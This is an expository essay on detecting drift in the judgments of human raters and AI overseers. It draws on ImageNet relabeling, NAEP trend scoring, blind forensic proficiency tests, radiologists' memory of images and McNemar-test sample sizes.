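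*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes several earlier attempts to fix ImageNet's labels. One team relabeled 40% of the validation images, and another had people check AI models' predictions on 20% of them. The new labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) removed more than half of the mistakes. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated error rates in ImageNet and other popular test sets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any category.

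Some corrections fix errors, while others reflect a change in the labeling rule. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so the label was clearly wrong. Another, labeled "computer mouse", shows a mouse but also a keyboard, a phone and a T-shirt. That label was right when the rule was one label per image and became incomplete when the rule changed. Volkov and colleagues also changed their own rule partway through. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Earlier projects had found several valid labels on between 11% and 21.6% of images, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instruction to mark everything.

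Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes of such differences. An error occurs when the annotator does not follow the instructions. An item is ambiguous when the instructions do not settle the answer, and impossible when it lacks the necessary information. The answer may also depend on personal values, or the label may come from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI model in a survey of human preferences. Harvey and colleagues mention managers who treated widespread disagreement as worker error and refused to pay large numbers of people, when the problem was probably in the instructions or the items. An auditor who mistakes ambiguity for drift could do similar harm. A new definition is even easier to mistake for drift, because it usually changes many labels in the same direction.

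The same mixture appears in recent corrections of tests for language models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove both wrong answers and ambiguous questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers did not have, so the 73% that were revised or marked uncertain should not all be counted as wrong. Deciding what counts as ambiguous is also a judgment. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two collections that pair sentences with logical formulas, acknowledges that there are no standard criteria for ambiguity and that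 other criteria might be equally defensible.

### Why most re-annotation cannot measure drift

ImageNet's labelers, instructions and interface all changed between 2012 and 2026, and any of these differences could change a label. The original labels came from crowd workers with minimal training, and the new ones came from seven people whom the researchers trained. The instructions changed from one label per image to all prominent objects, with new definitions for many categories. The new interface also displayed suggestions from AI models next to each photograph. Because everything changed together, the comparison cannot show how much of the 12% came from each difference or from a shift in human judgment over time, which may have contributed nothing.

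Audits also often recheck only cases that are likely to contain errors, so their results don't give the error rate for the whole dataset. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 programming tasks and kept 500 of them as a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. All 138 had passed the first review, so a verdict could only change from good to bad. Flawed tasks are also harder for a model to solve consistently, so these 138 probably contained more flaws than the rest. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, mean that at least 16% of the benchmark was flawed, but the audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks were. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026),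 a corrected set of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one AI system answered confidently but got no credit for, so the overall error rate remains unknown.

Labels can change a lot when the reviewers change, even if no time passes. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended until then. Software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed those tasks in parallel. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be. The difference is almost 7% of the benchmark. If OpenAI had used the agents one year and the engineers the next, its reviewers would have seemed to become stricter.

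Volkov and colleagues' project includes something closer to a snapshot audit. In a second phase, annotators return to images that the team has already labeled, but with the final guidelines and suggestions from stronger AI models. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. They may have been recognizing real mistakes or giving in to plausible suggestions, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model predictions can influence people. To find out whether the annotators' own standards had changed, the team would have to give them a random sample of the old images with the old guidelines and the original suggestions.

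## What happened where old cases were judged again on purpose?

The US government routinely judges old cases again in its National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students in mathematics, reading and other subjects and compares their results with those of earlier years. Many questions ask for a written answer, which a person scores using a guide. If scorers become stricter between assessments, students seem to have learned less, even if their answers are just as good.

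In trend scoring, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) gives current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares their scores with the original ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers that nine-year-olds wrote in 2012 and scorers judged again in 2020.

### How trend scoring works

NAEP scorers learn one question at a time and see each answer by itself on a screen. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* (2005), they had to match the old scores on a set of earlier answers closely enough before they could start on new ones. They kept receiving old answers throughout the scoring period and had to keep meeting the standard to continue. Staff also record how scorers dealt with unusual answers to each question and review this record before the next round.

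NCES measures how much disagreement is normal by having a second person score a random share of the new answers during each assessment, about 1,000 out of 20,000 in a large assessment and 500 out of 2,000 in a small one. The agreement between first and second scores becomes the benchmark. When later scorers judge the old answers, their agreement with the old scores should be within a set distance of that benchmark. NCES also sets a minimum for kappa.

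| Possible scores on the question | Allowed distance from the earlier agreement | Kappa should be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 8 percent | 0.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 10 percent | 0.6 |

Tying the tolerance to each question's history makes sense because expected agreement varies widely between questions. NCES expects agreement close to 100% on a simple mathematics question with two possible scores, but accepts 60% on a complex writing task with six possible scores.

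### What the tolerances can miss

Suppose that in the first year two scorers agree on 95% of 1,000 answers to a right-or-wrong question, and the first scorer marks half of the 1,000 right. Later scorers change 25 of the first scorer's marks from wrong to right and 105 from right to wrong. They therefore agree with the first scorer on 87% of the answers, 8 points lower than the first-year agreement, and kappa is 0.74, so the question passes both tests. But the share of answers marked right has fallen from 50% to 42% only because the later scorers are stricter.

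To catch such shifts, NCES also tracks the average score on the old answers. Because NAEP combines many questions, an 8-point shift on one of them matters less than it would for an overseer that gives only one kind of verdict, such as approving or blocking an agent's actions.

By the time a group of scorers passes, NCES has already trained them to the old standard and removed some who could not meet it. Trend scoring therefore measures the drift that remains after correction. To measure how far overseers had drifted on their own, an auditor would have to give them the old cases before any retraining.

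### What follows a failure

NCES retrains scorers who depart from the standard, or takes them off the question. If agreement on a question is too low, staff investigate why. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organization ETS, describes two further steps for when changes in scoring would distort the comparison between years. Statisticians can treat the question as two different questions, one for each year. The question then still helps to measure students within each year but no longer links the two years. In the most extreme cases, they drop the question.

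Statisticians can also find a problem from the students' results. For each year, they plot the chance of a given score on a question against how well students did on the whole test. If the curves for two years differ markedly, they may separate the question in the same way, as NCES's *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments* explains, though they rarely delete one. The curves can differ because scorers changed or because schools started teaching the topic differently. Each separated question leaves less evidence about the trend, and a change to the whole test can break the trend altogether, as when the writing test moved to computers in 2011.

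NAEP exists to compare students across years, so it can treat any departure from the old scores as a fault. A scorer who understands a question better than earlier scorers did must still score answers as they would have. For the same reason, NCES rarely changes a scoring guide after its first full use. NAEP therefore has little need to distinguish learning from corruption. A company that trains AI usually wants its overseers to get better at judging, so it can copy NAEP's measurements but can't assume that the earlier verdicts are right.

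### How the choice of cases can create false drift

The check on the average score can also be wrong, because it can show drift when nobody's standard has changed. According to NCES's web page *NAEP Scoring* (2008), supervisors monitor the old answers through reports of t-statistics, which divide the average change by its standard error, the amount the average would typically vary by chance. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess found in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) that both the t-statistic and the simple rate of agreement can mislead if the auditor chose the old answers by their original scores.

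Testing programs often use the original scores to choose which answers to rescore. Some take an equal number of answers with each score. NAEP chooses some answers in equal numbers per score and others in the original proportions, because very few students may have earned a particular score, and staff need enough examples to see what went wrong if scorers misapply the guide at that level.

Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 outputs, 100 of which break a rule, and on each reading it misjudges a random 10% of the violations and a random 10% of the harmless outputs. It correctly flags 90 violations and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless outputs, for a total of 180 flags. A year later, it rereads all 1,000 with the same skill and standard.

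| First reading | Outputs | Flagged on the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, violation | 90 | 81 |
| Flagged, harmless | 90 | 9 |
| Not flagged, violation | 10 | 9 |
| Not flagged, harmless | 810 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

The overseer again flags 180 outputs. If the auditor had repeated only the 180 outputs flagged the first time, the overseer would have flagged just 90 of them and seemed far more lenient than before. Half of the original flags were mistakes, and the overseer does not repeat most of those mistakes. The 90 new flags that make up the difference are among the 820 outputs the auditor would have left out. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

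Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 180 of each, the overseer would flag 90 of the previously flagged outputs and about 20 of the others, so the share flagged would seem to fall from 50% to about 30%. Collecting more cases makes this false drift look more certain, because the margin of error shrinks while the bias stays the same size.

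Donoghue and Sgammato tested this in a simulation, running 1,000 repetitions of each of 78,750 combinations of sample size, method of choosing answers and other conditions. When scoring standards had not changed, the usual t-test raised far too many false alarms if the sample had equal numbers of each score. The mixed sampling method, which resembles NAEP's, generally led to too many as well. False alarms stayed under control only when the sample had the original proportions of scores.

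The same effect makes the nurse's verdicts on a chatbot's medical answers look worse than they were. She reversed half of her 60 January rejections but only 7% of her 140 approvals. If her 40 reversals had been split evenly between the two, she would still have reversed a third of the rejections and a seventh of the approvals, because she had made fewer rejections. The sign of drift is that she reversed half of the rejections instead of a third.

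### Comparing with a second score from the original time

The simplest way to avoid false drift is to choose the repeated cases at random. An auditor who needs extra cases of a rare kind can weight the results to restore the original proportions. With 180 flagged and 180 unflagged outputs, the weighted share flagged on the second reading is 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 11%, or about 18%, matching the first reading. But Donoghue and colleagues warn that reweighting corrects only the expected value, and that the usual significance tests may still be wrong. Reweighting also can't help an auditor who repeated only the flagged cases, since there are no results for the rest.

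Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing later scores with second scores from the original time. For each possible first score, the auditor looks up the scores that a second rater gave at the time to cases with that first score, and compares them with the scores that later raters give to cases with the same first score. The auditor then combines the results. The best version gives more weight to first scores that were common originally. Regression to the mean affects both sets of second scores equally, so it cancels out.

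In the example, a second overseer would have read the 180 flagged outputs in the first year and flagged 90 of them. If the later reading also produces 90 flags, there is no sign of drift. If later overseers miss 20% of violations instead of 10%, they flag 81. The drift is then 9 outputs, while a direct comparison with the first reading would put it at 99. (Even 9 out of 180 could be chance.)

In the simulation, the best version of this method raised a false alarm about 2% of the time, no matter how the answers were chosen. It detected real changes in 79% of runs, averaged across conditions, some of which used samples of only 50 answers.

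The method requires planning, because a second reading from January can't be collected later. The second rater must also be as independent of the first as the later raters will be. If the same overseer rereads the flagged outputs after ten minutes and remembers most of the verdicts, 150 of the 180 might keep their flags. A later count of 90 would then look like a collapse in standards.

Expert scores can serve a similar purpose. The study that Measurement Inc. describes compared raters in each year from 2016 to 2018 with experts' scores on benchmark answers. If the benchmark answers are of the same kinds each year, choosing them by their expert scores affects every year about equally, so it shouldn't create a difference between years.

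Regression to the mean can also mislead when no time has passed. Donoghue and colleagues point out that the problem arises whenever one group of raters, or a piece of software, scores a set of cases and a different group reviews only some of them. Suppose an AI monitor flags 180 outputs and human reviewers, who see only those, confirm 90. The reviewers may still be as strict as the monitor, because they might have flagged another 90 outputs that the monitor passed, had they seen them.

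NAEP now has to compare human scoring with software scoring. Soldner and Muldoon (2026), in *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card*, announced that the 2026 reading assessment would introduce automated scoring, with results due in early 2027. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) argues for automated scoring partly on the grounds that the software does not drift, although people have to monitor it and may need to recalibrate it. NCES planned for people to keep scoring 5 to 10% of the answers to questions that the software handles. If staff choose those answers by the software's scores, they will have to allow for the same effect.

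### The same research idea, three weeks later

NAEP's scorers work from a detailed guide, and judgments made without one are harder to audit. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied judgments of the quality of research ideas, which are particularly open-ended. They recruited 63 researchers from six Duke University departments, ranging from mechanical engineering to sociology. Twenty-one were faculty members, and the rest were graduate students, postdoctoral fellows and research staff.

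Each scientist took two surveys, a median of 23 days apart, and rated seven ideas related to their field in each. An AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o generated six of the ideas. The seventh came from a published paper by other researchers and appeared in both surveys. An AI model summarized it in the same format as the others, and the researchers shuffled the order. The scientists did not know that an idea would be repeated. They rated every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

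The overall score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). A study would need roughly 200 scientists to have a good chance of detecting a shift of this size. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with several rules for excluding outliers. The rise was between 0.31 and 0.48 points each time, and it was significant under at least one rule. Their main analysis rightly keeps all 63 people, since choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the results would make a chance finding more likely.

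Individual scientists moved much more than the average did. The reliability of the overall score was 0.586, on a measure where 1 means that everyone gave the same score twice and 0 means that the first score is no guide to the second. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. Since a change involves two ratings, each with its own error, the smallest change in one person's score that an auditor could confidently call real is

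1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A scientist who gave the idea a 4 in the first survey and an 8 in the second might therefore not have changed their opinion. Errors like this largely cancel in an average, so the study could estimate the group's shift to within about 0.6 points, but it provides little information about any one person's shift.

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether scientists had changed what they valued. They modeled the overall score as a weighted sum of the scores on the eight criteria and let each weight differ between the surveys. Applicability and clarity counted most. An idea that was one standard deviation clearer than average scored about 0.55 points higher overall, while whether an idea broke with established thinking made almost no difference. None of the weights changed significantly between the surveys.

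The paper concludes that scientists' leniency drifts while their priorities stay stable. But neither the average shift in leniency nor the changes in the weights were significant, so the paper interprets one nonsignificant result as drift and the other as stability. The evidence that individuals are inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence for either claim.

The cause of any shift is also unclear. The idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the number of days between surveys, the time of day and the scientist's seniority did not significantly predict its score. To test whether familiarity with the survey raises scores, the researchers had a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas both times. Scores in this group rose by 0.13 points, but the confidence interval (−0.24 to 0.51) does not rule out a rise of 0.44.

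The published idea may also have looked better after several AI-generated ones, which the scientists generally rated much lower. Some scientists may also have read something in those three weeks that made the idea more convincing. The study can't separate the effects of this learning from those of contrast or familiarity.

### Whether the AI system's ideas had improved

For the first survey, the AI system generated 100 ideas for each participant, and an AI evaluator scored them on the eight criteria and picked six, using weights that the researchers had set by hand. Between the surveys, the researchers refitted the evaluator to the scores that faculty members had given, and it picked six ideas from the same 100 for the second survey. The scientists rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one.

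A study without a repeated idea might have reported this as progress. Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted each scientist's own shift:

corrected gain = change in the AI ideas' scores − change in the repeated idea's score

The average corrected gain was −0.156 points, so the improvement disappeared. But the confidence interval, from −0.766 to 0.454, still includes a gain of 0.29, so the result does not prove that the adjustment failed. A single repeated idea gives a very noisy estimate of each person's shift, and subtracting that estimate adds its noise to the result.

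The correction also assumes that the scientists became more generous toward AI-generated ideas by the same amount as toward the published one. The study's own figures give some reason to doubt this. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second survey had also been in the first. Without these overlapping ideas, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it. If the other 3.22 ideas gained 0.57 points and all six together gained 0.29, then the average change for the repeated AI ideas was about

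(6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) / 2.78 ≈ −0.03 points

This calculation is rough because the number of repeated ideas varied between participants, but it suggests that scores for AI ideas the scientists had already seen hardly changed. If so, subtracting 0.44 points from the AI ideas' gain removes too much, and the adjustment may have helped after all.

Regression to the mean may affect the repeated AI ideas as well. The refitted evaluator had learned from the first ratings, so it may have been slightly more likely to pick ideas that scientists had overrated. Those ideas would tend to score lower when rated again. Nobody chose the published idea by its first score, so its rise cannot come from this effect. Several published ideas per person would have given a much better estimate of the shift. Zhang and colleagues used only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes and they worried that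 a longer survey would tire participants.

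## How should repeated cases be hidden among new ones?

Repeated cases should reach overseers through the same queue as new ones, look like them, and make up a small share of the work. An overseer who remembers a case may repeat the old verdict instead of judging afresh, and one who suspects a test may take more care than usual. Either way, the auditor learns little about how that person normally judges.

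One crime laboratory already hides tests among real cases. Forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and *Blind testing in firearms* cites research in which they behaved differently during tests than in casework, which may make them look more accurate than they are. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced that analysts in five of its sections would not know whether a case was real or a test. Staff first studied how each section received its evidence so that the invented cases would arrive in the same way (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, count 144 such cases in the fingerprint section over about two and a half years. The laboratory also has case managers who stand between the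 analysts and whoever requested the analysis, since an analyst who could phone the detective might learn that the case was invented. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls this separation necessary for blind testing.

The Houston cases are new to the analysts, so they can measure accuracy but not drift. An auditor who repeats old cases also has to account for any memory of them.

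### From January to December

The audit of the nurse who judges a chatbot's answers about medicines starts in January. The auditor draws 400 answers at random, because choosing them by their verdicts can make her judgment appear to drift when it hasn't. The nurse judges 200 of them during her ordinary work, and the auditor sets the other 200 aside unseen.

The auditor then stores everything the nurse saw: the question, the answer, the version of the rules, the screen layout and any AI suggestion beside the answer. The time of day and the cases that came just before are also worth recording. *Validation of digital microscopy*, a review of studies that compare glass slides with scanned ones, recommends giving pathologists the same information about a case at every reading. If the nurse had an AI-written summary in January and a more persuasive one in December, nobody could tell whether her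 standard had changed or the summary had swayed her.

In December, the auditor removes dates, ticket numbers and anything else that shows the 200 old answers are old, and software inserts them into the nurse's queue at random points. If one case in twenty is a repeat, she has to judge 4,000 cases to finish all 200 repeats, which takes 40 working days at 100 cases a day. The "December" verdicts then cover two months, which makes it harder to tell when any change happened but keeps one bad afternoon from distorting the whole audit.

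Random order avoids two problems. Recognizing one case can help a person recognize the next if the cases come in the same order as before, according to *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018). People's judgments can also change during a session. The paper describes an analysis of several medical imaging studies in which readers worked faster as they went. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, toward the end they either missed more disease or raised fewer false alarms, but in sessions of 27 or 50 they did neither. If all the repeats came last in December, this effect could be mistaken for drift. Random order also spreads out the influence of neighboring cases, such as when a mediocre answer looks good after three terrible ones. It can't correct for a change in the overall mix of cases, which may have changed the nurse's standard for both old and new answers.

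No one who supervises the nurse or answers her questions should know which cases are repeats or what she decided in January. A supervisor who knew might ask "Are you sure?" only when she was about to change her mind. The software can keep the list of repeats hidden until she has given her last verdict.

Before looking at the December verdicts, the auditor writes down how to calculate the result, what to do with skipped cases, and how large a shift would warrant action. An auditor who picks the rules afterwards could report either drift or stability from the same data, as the outlier rules in Zhang and colleagues' study illustrate.

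### How long people remember a case

Memory can bias a second verdict toward the remembered answer or away from it. Haygood, a radiologist, once found two nodules on a chest X-ray, remembered that the same image had shown three, and kept looking until she found the third. A reader might also try so hard to ignore the remembered answer that they talk themselves out of it, or think they remember a case they have never seen.

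People may not notice that memory is influencing their repeat judgments. Haygood and Evans describe two readers who reread a set of cancer scans within two days and insisted that they remembered nothing. Their verdicts closely resembled those from the first reading, but when they read the scans again a month later, their verdicts differed significantly from both earlier sets. Two readers are a very small sample, but an auditor should not treat "I didn't recognize anything" as proof that memory played no part.

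Several experiments have measured conscious recognition directly. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016) had 11 radiologists memorize X-rays for three seconds each and then sort old images from new ones. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) gave 33 radiologists a harder task, because the "old" cases were different X-rays of the same patients. In each experiment below, half of the test images were old, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

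| Time since first viewing | Images | Sorted correctly | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Varied bones and joints | 72% | Evans and colleagues |
| 1 to 3 days | Chests | 67% | Haygood and Evans |
| About 35 hours (median) | Chests, new X-rays of the same patients | 65% | Fink and colleagues |
| About 50 days (average) | Varied bones and joints | 50% | Evans and colleagues |

Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, consider a gap of seven weeks between readings of the same case adequate. In the imaging experiments they reviewed, the gaps ranged from none to two years, with a median of 14 days, and over half of the reports left out at least one detail needed to judge the risk of memory bias. Practice still varies. In 2026, *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* reported a gap of one week, and *Bringing light to the reading room* reported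 one of more than six months.

Seven weeks may be too short for people who oversee AI systems to forget a case. Radiologists correctly sorted only 65% of chest X-rays, which look much alike, into ones they had seen and new ones, but they correctly sorted 85% of photographs of beaches, cities and other everyday scenes. A chatbot conversation about an odd personal problem is probably closer to the photographs. An engineer who spent an hour reviewing a coding agent's work has also had much longer than three seconds to memorize it. Haygood recognized one X-ray after four years because a tumor had visibly enlarged a channel in the bone.

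An auditor can leave out the most striking cases, but then learns nothing about how overseers judge them, and those cases may matter most. It also isn't always obvious which cases people will remember. Radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiments predicted this fairly well for images of bones and joints but not for images of chests.

Recognition may do less harm than these figures suggest. In *Image recognition and consistency of response*, Haygood, Ryan and colleagues studied radiologists who judged the position of a catheter twice. The radiologists were no more consistent on the images they recognized than on the others.

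The evidence from fingerprint examiners is better, because researchers compared their actual verdicts after short and long gaps. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners compared crime-scene prints with prints from known people. About seven months later, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs without being told they were repeats. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed verdicts became "inconclusive".

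Examiners first had to decide whether a crime-scene print was good enough to identify anyone. When the same print happened to come up twice in the original test, typically a week apart, they made the same decision 92.2% of the time. After seven months, they did so 89.7% of the time. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, and fading memory and real changes in judgment together seem to have added only about 2.5 percentage points.

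The long gap had a drawback, though. Only 72 of the 169 examiners in the first test took part in the main retest, and those 72 had wrongly excluded a larger share of true matches the first time than the other examiners (8.8% against 6.4%). A long gap also leaves more time for the facts or the rules to change.

### What each disguise costs

The simplest way to hide a repeated comparison of two answers from an overseer is to swap their order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight raters judged how similar two chatbot responses were, so the order should not have mattered. Each rater saw three pairs again in reverse order, with at least 12 other items in between. They gave exactly the same score as before in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

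These figures may overstate the raters' consistency. The raters spent about an hour on more than 80 items across two rounds, so a gap of 12 items could last under ten minutes. The scores for form and meaning also came from the second round, a day later, after the raters had seen every pair in the first. They were told not to anchor on their earlier ratings, but they could still have remembered them.

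For preferences, swapping the order also changes what the auditor measures. Suppose a rater who sees two equally good answers picks the left one 70% of the time. If the order stays the same, the rater gives the same verdict twice with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

and if the order is reversed, with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The flip rate is 42% in one case and 58% in the other, although the rater is equally inconsistent in both. The auditor can reverse a random half of the pairs and use the difference between the halves to measure how much the rater favors one side.

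Changing surface details is riskier. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* describes rotating each tissue image to a different angle at every session, which shouldn't alter the diagnosis. Text has no equivalent of rotation. Changing a patient's name is probably harmless, but changing the age can change the right dose, and smoother wording can make an answer seem more competent. Translation made no clear difference in Abercrombie and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, but the labels were so unstable that a small effect would have been hard to see. An auditor can test a disguise by randomly assigning overseers to judge either the original or the altered version on the same day. If approval differs by four points between the versions, the rewording may explain a four-point "drift" in the audit.

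Matched cases are new to the nurse, so she can't remember their text. The auditor's 200 locked-away answers come from the same random draw as the repeats, so she would probably have approved a similar share of them in January. But if she first judges them in December, the auditor has no earlier verdicts on them and can compare only averages, not calculate a flip rate. Chance differences between the two sets also add noise. With 200 answers in each set and 70% approval, the margin of error on the change is about 9 points, compared with about 6 for identical cases with a 20% flip rate. A close match can also feel familiar. The radiologists in Fink and colleagues' study said they remembered half of the patients they had seen before, even though the X-rays were new.

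The best use of the unseen answers may be to mix some of them in with the repeats. If the nurse approves 80% of the repeats in December but only 70% of the unseen January answers, familiarity may explain the apparent drift, though with 100 or 200 cases only a large difference would be convincing. The unseen answers also serve as decoys. A chatbot's style changes over a year, so January's answers may look dated in December, and an overseer could learn that a dated answer means a test. That clue is less useful if many of the dated answers are new to the overseer.

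A low share of repeats helps too. Fink and colleagues' radiologists also claimed to remember 20% of the patients they had never seen. Half of the patients in that test were old, so 71% of the "I remember" responses were right. At the same rates, with one repeat in twenty cases, only about 12% would be right:

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.12

An overseer who took extra care whenever a case felt familiar would then mostly be taking it on new cases.

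### Which cases to repeat

Most of the snapshot should be a random sample of ordinary work. *Relevance of the College of American Pathologists guideline* reports that guidelines for checking digital microscopes similarly require at least 60 cases that reflect the range and complexity of routine practice, and that 68% of the studies in its review used fewer. An auditor can then add extra cases of particular kinds and weight the results to account for them.

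Verdicts on clear cases rarely change. In Ulery and colleagues' study, examiners had at first agreed unanimously about the quality of 107 crime-scene prints, and on the retest they changed verdicts on only three of them. Among the prints they had disagreed about, at least one examiner changed a verdict on nearly half. Examiners also repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or moderate, but 69% of those they had rated difficult. A shift in an overseer's standard will therefore show first in borderline cases, where its ordinary inconsistency is also greatest. It is still worth including a few clear cases, because several reversals among them would be hard to dismiss as ordinary inconsistency.

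Some cases should have answers that the auditor can check, such as whether a stated dose is within the approved limit. Others should depend on values. For example, the nurse might have to decide whether an answer should urge a patient to see a doctor when the patient has said they can't afford a visit. No reference book answers that question, so the AI system learns only the overseer's standard, and a drift in that standard could go unnoticed for years. The auditor should sort the cases into these kinds in January, because calling a case "borderline" after seeing the verdict change doesn't explain the change.

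Part of the snapshot should stay unused for later audits, because cases become less useful with repetition. By the third December, the nurse might be seeing the same answer for the fourth time. Colleagues may have discussed it in a meeting, or a trainer may have used it as an example. The company may also have trained an AI assistant on the January verdicts, so that its suggestions now lead overseers back to the old standard. If the auditor has overseers judge an unused part of the snapshot each year, the next audit will have a baseline that nobody has rehearsed.

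### Telling overseers about the repeats

Researchers usually get participants' consent to the study but don't tell them that some cases are repeats. The fingerprint examiners consented in writing without being told that they had seen the prints before. Fink and colleagues' invitation described a study of an online reporting tool and did not mention memory. Neither approach suits a permanent workplace program, where people would eventually find out and might feel spied on.

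Houston's approach is a better model, since the laboratory announced the program publicly and hid only the individual cases. An employer can tell new overseers that some cases may repeat, why, and who will see the results. Such a warning doesn't seem to help people spot the repeats. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge* (Haygood, Liu and colleagues, 2013), eight radiologists knew in advance that they would have to identify repeated X-rays and five did not, and the two groups recognized them about equally well. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, and it did not test whether a warning makes people more careful.

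If the employer tells the overseer about the audit, it should do so before collecting the first snapshot, so that the same knowledge affects both sets of verdicts. Otherwise, an overseer who first hears about the audit in June may judge more strictly in December for that reason alone.

Overseers also need to know that nobody will cut their pay for changing a verdict. Otherwise they have a reason to keep private notes, look up old cases, and hide anything they have learned since their first verdict. Hidden repeats can be harder on people who review violent or sexual material, because they may have to look again at something they had hoped never to see twice. They should be able to refuse such repeats in advance. The auditor can give them unseen cases from the same period instead, although those may be just as distressing.

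## How many repeated cases does it take to detect a small shift?

If overseers change a quarter of their verdicts on a second viewing, as online workers did on difficult texts, an auditor needs about 200 repeated cases to have a good chance of detecting a net shift of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point shift takes about 800 cases, and a 2-point shift about 5,000. The auditor needs more cases if each overseer judges many of them.

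### Why only the flips matter

The nurse who judged 200 answers twice gave the same verdict both times on 160 of them. Those 160 cases add equally to her January and December approval rates, so the whole difference between the rates comes from the 40 verdicts she changed, 30 to approval and 10 to rejection.

If her standard had not moved, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how surprising the actual split would then be. The auditor squares the difference between the two kinds of flip and divides by their sum:

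(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Without drift, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore a poor explanation for the nurse's flips. The test assumes that the auditor did not choose the cases by their first verdicts. Donoghue and Sgammato found that choosing cases this way can create false drift.

A small p-value doesn't mean a large shift. If the nurse had judged 20,000 answers and flipped the same 40, the test would still give 10, but the net shift would be a tenth of a point. An auditor should therefore report the shift with its margin of error, which for n cases, a flip rate d and a net shift δ is about

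1.96 × √((d − δ²) / n)

For the nurse, this comes to 6 points, so her real shift is probably between 4 and 16 points.

With few flips, the result can depend on which version of the test the auditor uses. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The traditional "exact" version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, was too cautious. Its false-alarm limit was 5%, but its actual rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, so it missed more real changes. The mid-p version, which counts the observed split at half its probability, never exceeded a 5% false-alarm rate and detected more real changes.

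One of their examples is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed over-reactive airways and one recovered. The exact version of the test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.039. An auditor who found the same counts of changed judgments could therefore report either drift or no significant drift by choosing the version after seeing the data.

### From a shift to a sample size

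To plan an audit, the auditor first decides how small a shift matters. A standard formula, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* credits to a 1987 paper by Connor, then gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% level. (A pair is one case with its two verdicts.)

n = [1.96√d + 0.842√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

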